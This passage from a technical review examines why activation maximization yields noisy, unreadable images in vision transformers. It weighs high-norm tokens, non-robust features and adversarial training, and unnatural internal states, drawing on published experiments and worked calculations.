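*Artifacts and Attention Sinks* (2025) describes how high-norm tokens form in CLIP's ViT-L/14. Around layers 9 and 10, tokens with slightly larger activations start to suppress competing tokens, and the feed-forward parts magnify the difference. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) found that extreme activations and excess attention occur together in the equivalent tokens of language models, largely because modern transformers normalize each token before the attention and feed-forward parts instead of after them. Changing where normalization happens separated the two effects. Most ViTs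 also normalize before these parts, but the experiment did not include image models.

### How a few tokens could dominate the objective

DINOv2-g cuts an image of 224 by 224 pixels into 256 patches. If 2.37 percent of them are high-norm, that is about six per image. Taking five, a round 2 percent, and giving ordinary tokens a length of 1 and high-norm tokens a length of 10:

share of the sum of lengths = (5 × 10) / (5 × 10 + 251 × 1) = 50/301 ≈ 17%

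share of the sum of squares = (5 × 10²) / (5 × 10² + 251 × 1²) = 500/751 ≈ 67%

If six of 256 tokens are ten times as long as the rest, they supply 19 percent of the summed lengths and 71 percent of the summed squares. A single token 57 times as long as the rest, the extreme case in DINOv2-B, would supply 18 percent of the lengths and 93 percent of the squares. An objective that squares activations, which researchers sometimes use to excite a whole layer, would get most of its value from a few background patches.

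A single unit is a different matter. If it is a direction u in the layer, its activation summed over all patch tokens t_i is:

a = Σ u · t_i = Σ ‖t_i‖ cos θ_i

Here u has length 1 and θ_i is the angle between u and token i. The five high-norm tokens supply 17 percent only if every token lies at the same angle to u, but the high-norm tokens point in much the same direction. Delisle and Tan found that one direction held 96 percent of the variance among patch tokens after layer 8 of DINOv2-B, against 4 percent in the version trained with registers. A unit close to that direction would respond almost entirely to high-norm tokens, and a unit at right angles to it would not respond to them. A minority of units should therefore fail badly and the rest should be nearly unaffected, but the published failure is more widespread than that.

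Normalization limits the effect further. The network rescales every token to roughly the same length before each feed-forward block, so five long tokens contribute about 2 percent (5/256) of a typical feed-forward neuron's total input. The arithmetic therefore applies mainly to units read directly from the token vectors between layers.

The search follows the gradient, and a token that contributes a lot to the objective need not have a large gradient. Sun and colleagues found that extreme activations in language models produce nearly constant internal vectors. If the same holds in a ViT, the high-norm tokens could make up 67 percent of the objective and still barely influence the image, because a nearly constant vector has a gradient near zero. The greater risk is that the search creates new high-norm tokens. Turning one more ordinary token into a high-norm token adds 99 to the sum of squares,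 while lengthening all 251 ordinary tokens by 10 percent adds only about 53. Whether gradient ascent can create such tokens is unknown, since the measurements of high-norm tokens come from photographs and the search usually starts from noise.

### What the explanation predicts

If high-norm tokens cause the failures, images should get worse at the depths where those tokens appear, from about layer 15 in DINOv2-g and after layer 6 in OpenCLIP's ViT-B/16. Networks without such tokens, such as DINO, should give readable images at every depth, and adding registers should improve the images. Because high-norm tokens form on patches that resemble their neighbours, the search should favor flat areas or a texture repeated from patch to patch. That would explain the repeated fragments seen in many failed images better than it would explain irregular pixel noise.

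*Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (Varma, Rufail and colleagues, 2026) provides a little evidence on what the images might contain. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the 2.37 percent of patch tokens with the highest norms in DINOv2-small, and separately on the registers of the version of that network that has them. The features from the patch tokens mostly concerned background and texture, and those from the registers concerned objects and other high-level content. But the researchers worked at layer 8 of a network in which Darcet and colleagues had found no outliers. A percentage cutoff selects tokens in any network, so these may have been ordinary tokens.

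No published experiment appears to have maximized the same unit with and without registers. The two public versions of DINOv2 come from separate training runs, so a given neuron in one has no counterpart in the other. Test-time registers avoid this problem because they leave the weights unchanged. A researcher could choose units in DINOv2-L from layers before and after the high-norm tokens appear, then run the same search from the same starting noise with and without a test-time register. If the images improved only in the later layers, the tokens would be a cause of the failure. A simpler experiment would leave the high-norm tokens out of the sum, which would test their effect on the sum but not on attention.

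In the study by Colin and colleagues, participants given optimized images and photographs located SAE features better in DINOv3, which has registers built in, than in DINOv2. This is the nearest existing comparison, but it is weak because the two networks also differ in training data, training method and patch size. The face-like images in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* depended on layers 20 and 39 of V-JEPA 2, a 40-layer transformer trained on video. DINOv2-g has high-norm tokens at these depths. If V-JEPA 2 has them too, they don't prevent readable images, but whether it has them remains to be checked.

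### Failures without high-norm tokens

Convolutional networks have no patch tokens, yet ConvNeXt's optimized images were about as hard for CLIP to recognise as those of ViT-L/16. Something other than high-norm tokens must therefore be able to cause the failure, and it could also affect transformers.

In small transformers, high-norm tokens form too late in the network to explain all of the noise. Ghiasi and colleagues got noise from the keys, queries and values of ViT-B/16 in early layers as well as deep ones, whereas high-norm tokens form around the middle of a network. They explain the noise from the values especially poorly, because they barely showed in the values of OpenCLIP. However, the noise and the high-norm tokens were observed in different networks, and high-norm tokens depend on training.

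Most of the measured failures also involve class scores, and in a standard ViT the class score is computed from the class token, not from a sum over patches. High-norm tokens could still interfere by drawing the class token's attention away from informative patches. If they pass on little information, as in OpenCLIP, the gradient reaching the other patches would mostly become weaker. Adam largely corrects for a uniformly weak gradient, so this alone shouldn't turn a recognizable image into noise. If the high-norm tokens pass on global information, as in DINOv2, the gradient would reach the pixels by a longer route through them, and its effect on the image is harder to predict.

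High-norm tokens might still help explain why ViT-L/16 did so much worse than ViT-L/32 in the tests by Görgün and colleagues. With patches half as wide, ViT-L/16 has 196 patch tokens instead of 49, and a small patch of sky or grass is more likely to look like its neighbours. ViT-L/16 may therefore have more tokens to spare for other uses. Measuring token norms in both networks, on photographs and on their optimized images, would be an easy first check.

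## Non-robust features: patterns that models use and people cannot see

If networks rely on non-robust features, the noise in an optimized image may accurately show what excites the unit. In the explanations so far, the noise comes from a fault in the image prior, the search or the choice of unit. If the noise is accurate, a researcher could get a readable image of everything the unit uses only by training the network differently.

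### How a faint pattern can outweigh a visible one

The idea comes from research on adversarial examples. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. In a problem with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

E[ y · f(x) ] > 0

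A useful feature is robust if it still agrees with the label after an opponent has made the most damaging change δ to each image, within a small limit ε:

E[ min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0

A non-robust feature is a pattern that helps predict an image's label but becomes unreliable when someone makes small, deliberately chosen changes to the pixels. Ordinary training rewards only correct predictions, so it does not favor robust features over non-robust ones.

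Suppose a classifier separates cats from dogs using two patterns. The strength of a visible fur pattern averages +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, with a variance of 1. A faint texture averages +0.1 for cats and −0.1 for dogs, with a variance of 0.001. If both follow a bell curve, using the fur alone misclassifies about 16 percent of animals, and using the texture alone misclassifies less than 0.1 percent. The texture is much better evidence, but a change of 0.2 turns a typical cat's texture into a typical dog's.

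Ilyas and colleagues derive the best classifier for this kind of problem. It weights each pattern by its mean divided by its variance, which gives 1 for the fur and 100 for the texture. Activation maximization follows the gradient, which equals these weights, so 99.99 percent of the energy it adds to the image goes into the faint texture.

Adversarial training changes the weights. At every step, the program searches for the small change to each photograph that misleads the network most, then trains the network to classify the changed photograph correctly. In the two-class problem, this has the same effect as replacing each variance σ² with a larger one:

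σ_r² = σ²/2 + 1/λ + √( σ²/λ + σ⁴/4 )

λ falls as the permitted change grows. At λ = 4, the variances become 1.46 for the fur and 0.27 for the texture, and the weights become 0.69 and 0.38. The texture's share of the added energy drops to 23 percent, so the fur dominates the optimized image.

### Training on labels that match only the invisible changes

To test whether real networks learn such patterns, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which almost every label looks wrong. They started with a photograph of a cat, for example, and picked a target class such as "ship". They then used gradients to change the pixels until an ordinary classifier classified the image as a ship, keeping the total change below a small limit. This resembles activation maximization, but the search starts from a photograph and must stay close to it. Zhu and Cangelosi use activation maximization itself to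 make adversarial examples.

The changed photograph still looked like a cat, but the researchers labeled it "ship" in the new training set. After changing and relabeling every photograph in this way, they trained a new classifier on the set and tested it on ordinary, correctly labeled photographs. The table shows the percentage it classified correctly. CIFAR-10 has ten classes of tiny photographs, and Restricted ImageNet groups part of ImageNet into nine broad classes such as dog, bird and fish.

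| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Changed photographs, target class picked at random | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Changed photographs, same target for every photograph of a class | 43.7 | 64.4 |

With random targets, the small changes may also carry a little visible evidence for the target class. The researcher Gabriel Goh found that this leakage could account for a small part of the accuracy. It can't explain the last row, where every cat carries the same wrong label, so a classifier that relied on whiskers and ears would call real cats ships. The classifier in that row still reached 43.7 percent on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10 percent, by using the invisible changes.

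Different networks can use the same patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on changed photographs made with a ResNet-50. The better an architecture learned from them, the more often the ResNet-50's adversarial examples also fooled ordinary networks of that architecture. But some adversarial examples do not contain useful patterns. Preetum Nakkiran constructed image changes that fooled one network but not others, and a classifier could not learn from them.

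Researchers also disagree about how useful the patterns are outside this setting. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that if non-robust features were as useful as ordinary ones, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone. Even if it can't, a classifier may still rely on them for its class scores, which activation maximization targets in most of the measured failures.

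### Readable images from adversarially trained ResNets

If ordinary training causes the noise, adversarial training should remove it, even with the same architecture and size. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues tested this on pairs of ResNet-50s in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019). Their adversarial training allowed changes to each image with a Euclidean (L2) norm of up to 3, where each colour value lies between 0 and 1. Spread evenly over the image's 150,528 values, that changes each one by about two of the 255 brightness levels.

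They then maximized single units in the layer just before the class scores, taking 200 steps from a photograph or noise, without a penalty, random transformations or Fourier parameterization. The ordinary network's images looked meaningless and often stayed close to the starting image. The adversarially trained network produced easily recognisable patterns such as stripes. Each of its units produced the same pattern from different starting images, and that pattern also appeared in the test photographs that activated the unit most.

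Engstrom and colleagues found that VGG16 gave the best images among ordinary networks. But even with the standard techniques of jitter and random rotations, its images were much harder to recognise than those from an adversarially trained ResNet-50 without either technique. Adversarial training therefore does more than restore the image quality that researchers got from older networks in the mid-2010s.

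It also produces a different network, with much lower accuracy on ordinary photographs. The last column shows the percentage of ImageNet photographs that each network still classified correctly after an attack of the same size as in training.

| Network | Training | Ordinary photographs | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | ordinary | 73.4 | 0.35 |
| ResNet-50 | ordinary | 76.1 | 0.13 |
| ResNet-50 | adversarial | 57.9 | 35.2 |

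For class scores, the evidence comes from *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019), which used one adversarially trained ResNet-50 to push images towards a chosen ImageNet class. Each search started from a random blur with roughly the colours and layout of that class, which is a mild image prior. The resulting images had an Inception score of 259, compared with 233 for BigGAN, a leading image generator of the time, and 332 for real photographs. But their Fréchet inception distance, where lower is better, was 36.0, compared with 7.4 for BigGAN.

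Santurkar and colleagues point out that their images are essentially adversarial examples, which other classifiers tend to classify with high confidence, and this raises the Inception score. The images are recognisable, but the Fréchet Inception distance is a better measure of how realistic they are.

A readable image may not show the object either. When the researchers trained a classifier to tell horses from zebras, using a different kind of limit on the changes, maximizing its scores altered the background instead of the animal. The task was so easy that the network had apparently learned little about stripes.

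### Adversarially trained transformers

The closest equivalent for a transformer is *CLIPAG* (Ganz and Elad, 2023), which continued training a public CLIP model on adversarially changed photographs with captions. The model's image encoder is a ViT-B/32 with 88 million parameters. The changes were limited to 1.5, about one brightness level per colour value. The unit being maximized is the direction in the encoder's output that corresponds to a given text.

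In the ordinary CLIP model, the gradient with respect to the pixels was meaningless and showed strong blocks along the patch grid. After adversarial training, the gradient followed shapes that matched the text.

Ganz and Elad measured the difference with CLIPDraw, a program that changes the curves of a drawing until CLIP matches it to a text. They made 100 drawings in each of four conditions, with and without random transformations at each step. Two other CLIP models then picked the best match for each drawing from the 100 texts. The table shows the percentage of drawings they matched to the right text.

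| CLIP model guiding the drawing | Random transformations | ConvNeXt judge | ViT-H/14 judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | no | 2 | 1 |
| Adversarially trained | no | 19 | 32 |
| Ordinary | yes | 31 | 70 |
| Adversarially trained | yes | 52 | 72 |

Without transformations, the ordinary model's drawings did no better than guessing, even though their smooth curves can't represent pixel noise. The adversarially trained model's drawings did much better. With transformations, the difference between the two models was still large according to one judge and almost zero according to the other. A good image prior can therefore provide much of the benefit of adversarial training, at least for drawings.

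Ganz and Elad also optimized pixels directly for 1,000 steps, with random crops and other transformations but no total variation penalty. On 100 captions, their images matched the text better than images from a standard method that combines CLIP with a learned generator (36.8 against 33.4 on a similarity scale). They report no score for ordinary CLIP under the same pixel search. The search also worked when it started from random noise. According to *Text-to-Image Generation Via Energy-Based CLIP* (2024), the need for such transformations suggests that the gradients are not informative enough to produce a realistic image from a single view.

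The architecture mattered less than the training. In a shorter experiment, adversarially trained versions of ViT-B/32, ViT-B/16 and a ConvNeXt all gave satisfactory images, although the ConvNeXt's colours were more saturated and the ViT-B/16 produced some visual artifacts. Ganz and Elad suspect that the artifacts appear because smaller patches allow finer changes. Görgün and colleagues' worse result for ViT-L/16 than for ViT-L/32 is consistent with this explanation. Adversarial training may reduce this effect of patch size without removing it. The experiment shows that transformers can give readable images after adversarial training, but it did not include very large ones.

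Adversarial training also changes what a transformer attends to in photographs. In *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components* (2022), the attention heads in the last layer of a normally trained DeiT-S, a small ViT, were mostly alike and attended to few patches. After adversarial training, different heads attended to different objects and parts. The same change appeared in XCiT.

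### Why the gradients become readable

Adversarial training could make images readable without removing anything useful. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, start from the fact that photographs fill only a thin sheet, or manifold, in the space of all images. Any small change to a photograph has one part that moves along the sheet, towards other natural images, and another that leaves it. For small random changes, the response to a change equals the gradient multiplied by that change. Averaging the squares gives:

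(squared response to changes off the sheet) / (squared response to all changes) = ‖∇_off f‖² / ‖∇f‖²

Here ∇_off f is the part of the gradient that points off the sheet. If a network's output hardly changes when the image moves off the sheet, its gradient lies mostly along the sheet and so looks like a plausible change to a photograph.

Adversarial training doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of change. But a classifier has to respond to changes along the sheet to tell a cat from a dog, while it seems to lose little by ignoring changes off it. Adversarial training should therefore remove sensitivity off the sheet first. In experiments with ResNet18s on CIFAR-10, Srinivas and colleagues found that as training for robustness grew stronger, sensitivity off the sheet fell while sensitivity along it stayed roughly constant. With still stronger training, both fell and accuracy dropped steeply.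 The gradients looked most natural at the intermediate stage, when the networks were still accurate.

This result challenges the account given by Ilyas and colleagues. If a network can lose most of its sensitivity to noise and stay accurate, much of that sensitivity was not helping it, and some of the noise in an optimized image would come from this unhelpful sensitivity. However, Srinivas and colleagues estimated the sheet with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it. Compression tends to lose faint detail, so the method may count some useful patterns as lying off the sheet. The drop in the ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy from 76.1 to 57.9 percent is easier to explain if adversarial training removes useful patterns, but the two studies used different networks, data and strengths of training.

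The theory also helps to explain why added noise matters so much in the recipe of Ghiasi and colleagues for ViTs. Averaging a network's response over many noisy copies of an image gives a smoothed network:

f̂(x) = E[ f(x + n) ], with n random noise

The noisy copies in Ghiasi and colleagues' search are a form of randomized smoothing, another way of making a network robust. Ganz and Elad found that randomized smoothing reduced the blocks in the gradient of the ordinary CLIP and made the gradient fit the text somewhat better, though less than adversarial training did. The noisy copies make the network more robust during the search without changing its weights. This may be why Zimmermann and colleagues got unintelligible images for the same neurons when they weakened the noise.

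Superposition is a rival explanation for the same experiments. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose that an attack slightly activates many features that overlap with the target. Searching for the image that maximizes a class score might do the same. Adversarial training reduced superposition in small artificial networks that represented 100 features in 20 dimensions. In ResNet18s, sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations of more robust networks more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. Strong attacks also raised the number of active features in the last stage of a ResNet18 from 126 to 351.

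Under this account, training on the changed photographs worked because the changes contained mixtures of patterns that are useful in themselves. The readable images from adversarially trained networks therefore don't show which of the two explanations is right. Gorton and Lewis could not vary superposition directly in a real network, so their evidence for ResNet18 shows only that robustness affects superposition. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (Gao, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) found that adversarial training changed a ViT's attention but did not fundamentally change its sparse features. However, that training used low- and high-frequency corruptions of the images, so the result may not apply to the worst-case pixel changes in the other studies.

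### High-frequency noise from a network that hardly needs it

When Ghiasi and colleagues removed the high frequencies from ImageNet test photographs, ResNets lost much of their classification accuracy and ViTs lost far less. The result seems to contradict this explanation. If a ViT barely uses fine detail, its optimized images should contain little of it, yet Fel and colleagues measured an excess of high frequencies in them.

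The two results measure different things. Removing high frequencies shows how much the fine detail in photographs contributes to a prediction, and that detail is weak. A gradient shows how much the score would rise if the detail became stronger. In a simple linear example, a class score depends on one slow wave and one fast wave:

score = 1 · s_slow + 5 · s_fast

In a photograph, s_slow might be 1 and s_fast 1/112, the ratio for waves of 1 and 112 cycles. The score is then 1 + 5/112, or about 1.045, and removing the fast wave lowers it by only about 4 percent. But a step of plain gradient ascent on the pixels changes each wave in proportion to its weight in the score, so 25/26, or 96 percent, of the energy it adds goes into the fast wave. Removing fine detail from an image can therefore barely change a network's score, while optimizing an image for that score can fill it with fine detail.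 The Fourier parameterization works against this, but it has to suppress tens of thousands of fast waves at once.

Some of the high frequencies may also come from the patch grid. The blocks that Ganz and Elad saw in CLIP's gradient have sharp edges, and a sharp edge contains high frequencies even when the pattern inside each block is smooth. The definition of a non-robust feature also does not depend on frequency. A faint change of colour over half the image could qualify, just as a fine texture could, so the filtering experiment does not rule out coarse non-robust features.

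### What changed between VGG and newer networks

VGG16 was as fragile as ResNet-50 in Engstrom and colleagues' tests. Under attack, its accuracy was practically zero on ImageNet and 2.2 percent on Restricted ImageNet, where ResNet-50 kept 4.7 percent. Yet VGG16 gives some of the best optimized images of any ordinary network, so fragility alone can't explain why newer networks give worse ones. An attack of this size defeats both networks almost completely, so it may hide differences in how they respond to smaller changes.

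*Adversarial Alignment* (2023) found that networks with higher ImageNet accuracy required larger and more visible changes to an image before they gave a different answer, so they were more robust in the usual sense. But those changes matched the features that people use to recognise objects less closely. If activation maximization relies on the same patterns, more accurate networks should give less readable images even though they are harder to fool. The paper also describes a training routine, the neural harmonizer, that encourages networks to use the same features as people. Attacks on the resulting networks targeted those features. Running activation maximization on a ViT with and without this training would test whether matching human features makes the images more readable.

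Better networks may also make the usual image priors less effective. Jitter removes only the part of a response that depends on how the image lines up with the network, and Gruver and colleagues found that small shifts affect larger and more accurate networks less. A non-robust feature that a large network detects at every position would survive jitter, while the same feature in VGG16 might not. This would explain why non-robust features spoil the images of newer networks more, and size and training could both contribute. This explanation is only an inference from separate experiments, and it doesn't account for why the small DenseNet121 did so badly in Görgün and colleagues' comparison.

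### What a readable image leaves out

Ilyas and colleagues argue that image priors hide patterns that are meaningful to the network, and that an explanation can't be both readable and faithful while the network relies on non-robust features. If they are right, a clean picture of a goldfish would show that the network uses orange scales and fins, but not that it relies mostly on them. Anyone who predicted the network's behaviour from the picture would miss mistakes caused by the hidden patterns.

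Adversarial training avoids this problem only by replacing the network. Images made from the new network faithfully show what it detects, but studying that network reveals little about the patterns the ordinary one relied on. The ResNet-50 also lost 18 percentage points of accuracy, and the network Santurkar and colleagues used to make their ImageNet images was only 45 percent accurate.

People may be able to see these patterns to some degree. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) discusses an experiment in which people had to guess which label a computer had given to an adversarial image. They did well above chance on most images. Some of what looks like noise may therefore be recognisable to someone who knows the possible labels, even if nobody could name it unprompted.

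The experiments with changed photographs show that networks use faint patterns in photographs, but not that the noise from an unrestricted search consists of the same patterns. A researcher could check this by running activation maximization on every class score of a ViT, labelling each optimized image with its class, and training a new classifier on those images alone. If the classifier recognised ordinary photographs, the noise would contain patterns that the ViT could use. If it failed, the noise might resemble Nakkiran's examples, which activate one network and carry no information about anything else.

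## Activations and internal states unlike those of natural images

An optimized image that strongly activates one network but produces no meaningful response in any other may work by causing internal states that photographs never cause. Training shapes a network's responses to photographs and leaves its responses to everything else largely to chance. Nothing keeps the search near photographs, so it can exploit those other responses.

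This explanation combines two claims. The first, excess activation, is that the search drives the chosen unit far above its natural activation range, the values it takes on real images. The second, unnatural internal states, is that the search puts the layers before the unit into patterns of activity that no real image produces. The evidence for the two claims differs, and so do the remedies, though the claims are easy to confuse.

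### How the two claims come apart

Suppose a unit adds up 100 channels of the layer below, each with a weight of 0.1. A photograph of a bird excites ten of these channels to 4 and leaves the rest at zero, so the unit's activation is 0.1 × 10 × 4 = 4. An optimized image could excite all 100 channels to 0.4 and reach the same activation. The unit and every channel would then be within their natural ranges, but no photograph weakly excites all 100 channels at once. Internal states can therefore be unnatural even when no single activation is unusually high.

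If a unit's activation exceeds the highest value that any photograph gives, the layer below must be in a state that no photograph produces, because the same state would give the same activation. A program can avoid this excess by stopping the search once the unit reaches the level that a strongly exciting photograph gives. If unnatural internal states spoil the image, stopping early won't be enough, and the search will also need some constraint on the layers' states.

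### Why a maximum is unlike a typical image

Zhou and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect trouble from any search for a maximum. The usual objective, a(x) − λR(x), corresponds to a probability distribution over images:

π(x) ∝ exp( a(x) − λR(x) )

Activation maximization with a penalty can be treated as a search for the mode, or most probable image, of a distribution that favors images with a small penalty that strongly activate the unit. With very many dimensions, the mode can be nothing like typical samples from the distribution.

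Their example is the Gaussian distribution. Suppose a program draws every colour value of an image independently from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Zero is the most probable value for each of them, so the most probable image consists entirely of zeros, which would be flat grey if zero stood for medium grey. The squared distance between a typical sample and this flat image is the sum of 150,528 squares that average 1 each, so the distance is:

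√150,528 ≈ 388

The random variations in such a long sum nearly cancel, so almost every sample lies between 386 and 390 from the flat image. A bound proved by Zhou and colleagues implies that the chance of a sample coming within 194, half the typical distance, is at most e^(−21,168), or roughly 1 in 10^9,193. The flat image is more probable than any other single image, but the space has vastly more volume at a distance of 388 than near the flat image.

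The example can include a unit that responds to a pattern u of length 1, so that its activation is a(x) = u · x. Ordinary samples give activations around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Activation maximization looks for the x that maximizes 5a(x) − ‖x‖²/2, where the penalty term matches the bell curve. That x, the mode, is exactly 5u, with an activation of 5. Samples from the distribution this objective defines also have an average activation of 5, but each consists of 5u plus an ordinary sample, so it lies about 388 from the mode. A sample can therefore activate the unit as strongly as the mode does and have almost nothing else in common with it.

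Zhou and colleagues show that an optimizer that ends up near the mode still misses the typical images unless its error is about as large as their distance from the mode. In this example, different random starts would have to scatter the results by hundreds of units to reach the typical images.

The argument is less relevant to the failure on transformers than it may seem. In the Gaussian example the mode is smoother than a typical image, but the failed images are noisier than photographs, so the noise must come from how the network responds. GoogLeNet and ViT-L/16 also have the same number of input dimensions when both take images of this size, so dimension can't explain why only one gives readable images. An atypical image may even explain a unit better than a typical one, because the mode 5u shows only the pattern u, while a typical sample adds variation nearly 80 times as long as 5u.

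### Whether excess activation spoils the image

Optimized images often excite units more than photographs do. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, found a large gap in activation between the two in an ordinary ResNet-50. The gap was smaller in an adversarially trained ResNet-50, where a photograph activated some units slightly more than the optimized image did. Adversarially trained networks also give more readable images, so readability seems to improve as the gap shrinks. But adversarial training changes much else in a network, including its sensitivity to faint patterns, so this comparison doesn't show which change makes the images more readable.

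An optimized image can stay readable even when it produces higher activations than natural images do. The optimized face that raised the predicted response of the brain's face area about fourfold was still recognisable as a face. Images can also be hard to read without such an excess. Görgün and colleagues optimized images for 90 inner neurons of a ResNet50 and compared the neurons' activations on them with those on the 50 photographs that excited each neuron most. The chance that a randomly chosen optimized image excited the neuron more than a randomly chosen photograph from that set was 0.31 for the Fourier parameterization and 0.26 for MACO. People still found MACO's images of inner neurons hard to match to the photographs.

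The two findings on ResNet-50 seem to conflict, but the recipes differed. Geirhos and colleagues used the standard recipe from *Feature Visualization*. Görgün and colleagues' baselines used heavy crops and added noise, which make a high activation much harder to reach. Whether a unit leaves its natural range depends partly on the recipe.

Zhou and colleagues trained a transcoder, a variant of the sparse autoencoder, on one layer of a DINOv3 model and randomly chose 100 of its features from those with high activations. For each feature, they generated images with three methods, tuning each method until its images activated the feature about as strongly as the four ImageNet photographs that activated it most.

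The first method was MACO. The second, DiffExplainer, searches for a text prompt that makes Stable Diffusion draw images that excite the feature. The third was their own method, EnergyDPS, which starts from noise and uses a diffusion model to remove it in many small steps, as in ordinary image generation. At each step, the program estimates the finished image, computes how changing the current image would affect the feature's activation on that estimate, and adjusts the image slightly to increase the activation. EnergyDPS aims to sample natural images that excite the feature, rather than find the image that excites it most.

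Four people and two AI models rated the results without knowing which method had produced them, using the same 1-to-4 scale as in the comparison of neurons and SAE features.

| Method | Average activation | Four human raters | GPT-5.4 | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 16.5 | 2.02 | 2.09 | 2.57 |
| DiffExplainer | 15.3 | 1.79 | 2.14 | 1.90 |
| EnergyDPS | 16.2 | 2.88 | 2.90 | 3.09 |

Zhou and colleagues' summary gives human scores of 1.92 for MACO and 2.92 for EnergyDPS. Those figures match the average of only three of the four human raters, but the table uses all four. One human rater gave MACO 1.02 and EnergyDPS 3.57, while the other three scored them only 0.13 to 0.42 apart. All six raters preferred EnergyDPS, but the size of its lead among the human raters is mostly due to one person.

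MACO's images often contained high-frequency artifacts even though they only matched the activation of strongly exciting photographs, so excess activation can't have caused those artifacts. However, the model was the convolutional version of DINOv3, "DINOv3 ResNeXt Large", so the result doesn't show that excess activation is harmless in a ViT. The closest evidence from a transformer is the ablation on FlexiViT, where the Fourier images had lower class scores than MACO's but still looked less natural.

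DiffExplainer scored low even though its images came from a generator of realistic pictures and had roughly natural activations. A realistic style and a normal activation level did not make the feature's meaning clear. Zhou and colleagues think that many features are too hard to put into words for a text prompt to describe them adequately.

EnergyDPS's lead shows that a better picture can produce the same activation, but some of that picture's clarity comes from the diffusion model, a familiar weakness of learned generators. When the researchers replaced the model with one trained on 70,000 photographs of faces, an automatic image-quality score fell from 0.58 to 0.48.

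Zhou and colleagues also describe how the images for one feature changed as its activation rose. Images with low activation showed green surfaces with lines like those of a tennis court, and images with high activation showed a tennis ball. Raising the activation narrowed the images to one part of what the feature responds to. The diffusion model kept the images realistic throughout, so higher activation alone did not turn them into noise.

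### Different paths through GoogLeNet

Geirhos and colleagues tested whether optimized images put a network's layers into unnatural states by comparing GoogLeNet's activity, layer by layer, for photographs and optimized images. They optimized the images for class scores because it is clear what those should respond to. A good optimized image for "cat" should activate much the same channels as a photograph of a cat, including those that detect paws or fur.

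They picked ten ImageNet classes at random and made ten optimized images for each with the standard recipe. They ran these images and correctly classified photographs through the network and recorded the activations in its 138 layers and sublayers. For each pair of images, they ranked a layer's activations from lowest to highest and calculated how well the two rankings agreed, which gives a rank correlation ρ. They then placed the result on a scale between two baselines:

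similarity = (ρ_opt − ρ_diff) / (ρ_same − ρ_diff)

Here ρ_opt is the average correlation between optimized images and photographs of the same class, ρ_same is the average between two photographs of the same class, and ρ_diff is the average between photographs of different classes. A similarity of 1 means that, in this layer, an optimized image of a cat correlates with cat photographs as strongly as another cat photograph does. A similarity of 0 means that it correlates with them no more strongly than a photograph of an aeroplane does.

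The similarity was close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers and rose in the last third. Two other similarity measures showed the same pattern. The rise is unsurprising because the search increases a score that the network computes directly from its last layers. The network processes the optimized images differently from photographs before reaching that score. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that these images do not explain how the network processes photographs.

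Low similarity in the earliest layers means little, because those layers respond to edges and colours, and photographs of the same class are hardly more alike there than photographs of different classes. The researchers left out the few layers where the two baselines differed by less than 0.01. They also compared activations position by position, so a difference in layout lowers the similarity even when the content is the same. But the middle layers detect object parts, so if an optimized image of a cat shows how the network recognises cats, its activations there should resemble those of a cat photograph.

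Geirhos and colleagues used two other collections of photographs to test whether any unfamiliar image might follow an unusual path. ImageNet-V2 contains new photographs of the ImageNet classes, on which ordinary networks lose roughly 10 to 15 percent in accuracy. NINCO contains only objects outside those classes. In both collections, photographs of the same class still caused more similar activity to one another than optimized images did to ImageNet photographs, except in the last few layers. An ordinary change of subject or source therefore doesn't seem to explain the result. The check could be stricter, because it compares the new photographs with one another rather than with ImageNet photographs. Two photographs of an unfamiliar animal may cause similar activity even if that activity is unlike anything ImageNet photographs cause.

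Geirhos and colleagues ran this check only on GoogLeNet and say that other networks might give different results, so it provides limited evidence about transformers. Activation maximization gained its reputation on GoogLeNet, whose optimized images are among the easiest to read. Yet those images passed through most of the network along paths unlike those of natural images. An image can thus be readable despite unnatural internal states, at least to the degree found there. Such states could explain the failure on ViTs only if they were more extreme in a ViT or affected the parts of the network that determine whether the image is readable. Repeating the check on a ViT-B/16, with units that give readable images and units that give noise, would show whether the two groups differ in their internal states.

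Even the more readable images from adversarially trained networks are easy to distinguish from photographs. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small classifier to separate ImageNet photographs from images optimized for GoogLeNet, including some from partway through the search. It was 99.5 percent accurate on new images and, without further training, 99.2 percent accurate when the optimized images came from the adversarially trained ResNet-50.

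### What a unit's highest point reveals

Even an optimized image that was readable and produced perfectly natural internal states would show only where the unit's activation is highest. Geirhos and colleagues prove that this reveals little about the unit's other responses.

In the theorem's setting, a person sees the images with the highest and lowest activations, along with both values, and must predict the unit's activation on a new image. Guessing the midpoint between the two values is never wrong by more than half the range. Under the theorem, no rule can guarantee a smaller error for neural networks in general, because for every unit and every rule, there is another unit with the same two extreme images and values on which the rule is wrong by at least half the range.

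Two units could both give 0 for a flat grey image and 1 for one picture of a goldfish, while one gives about 0.9 to every photograph containing something orange and the other gives about 0.1 to everything except near copies of that picture. Activation maximization yields the same image for both, despite their different responses to photographs. A second theorem shows that such images can't even guarantee a correct answer to whether a unit's response to a new image is closer to its maximum or its minimum.

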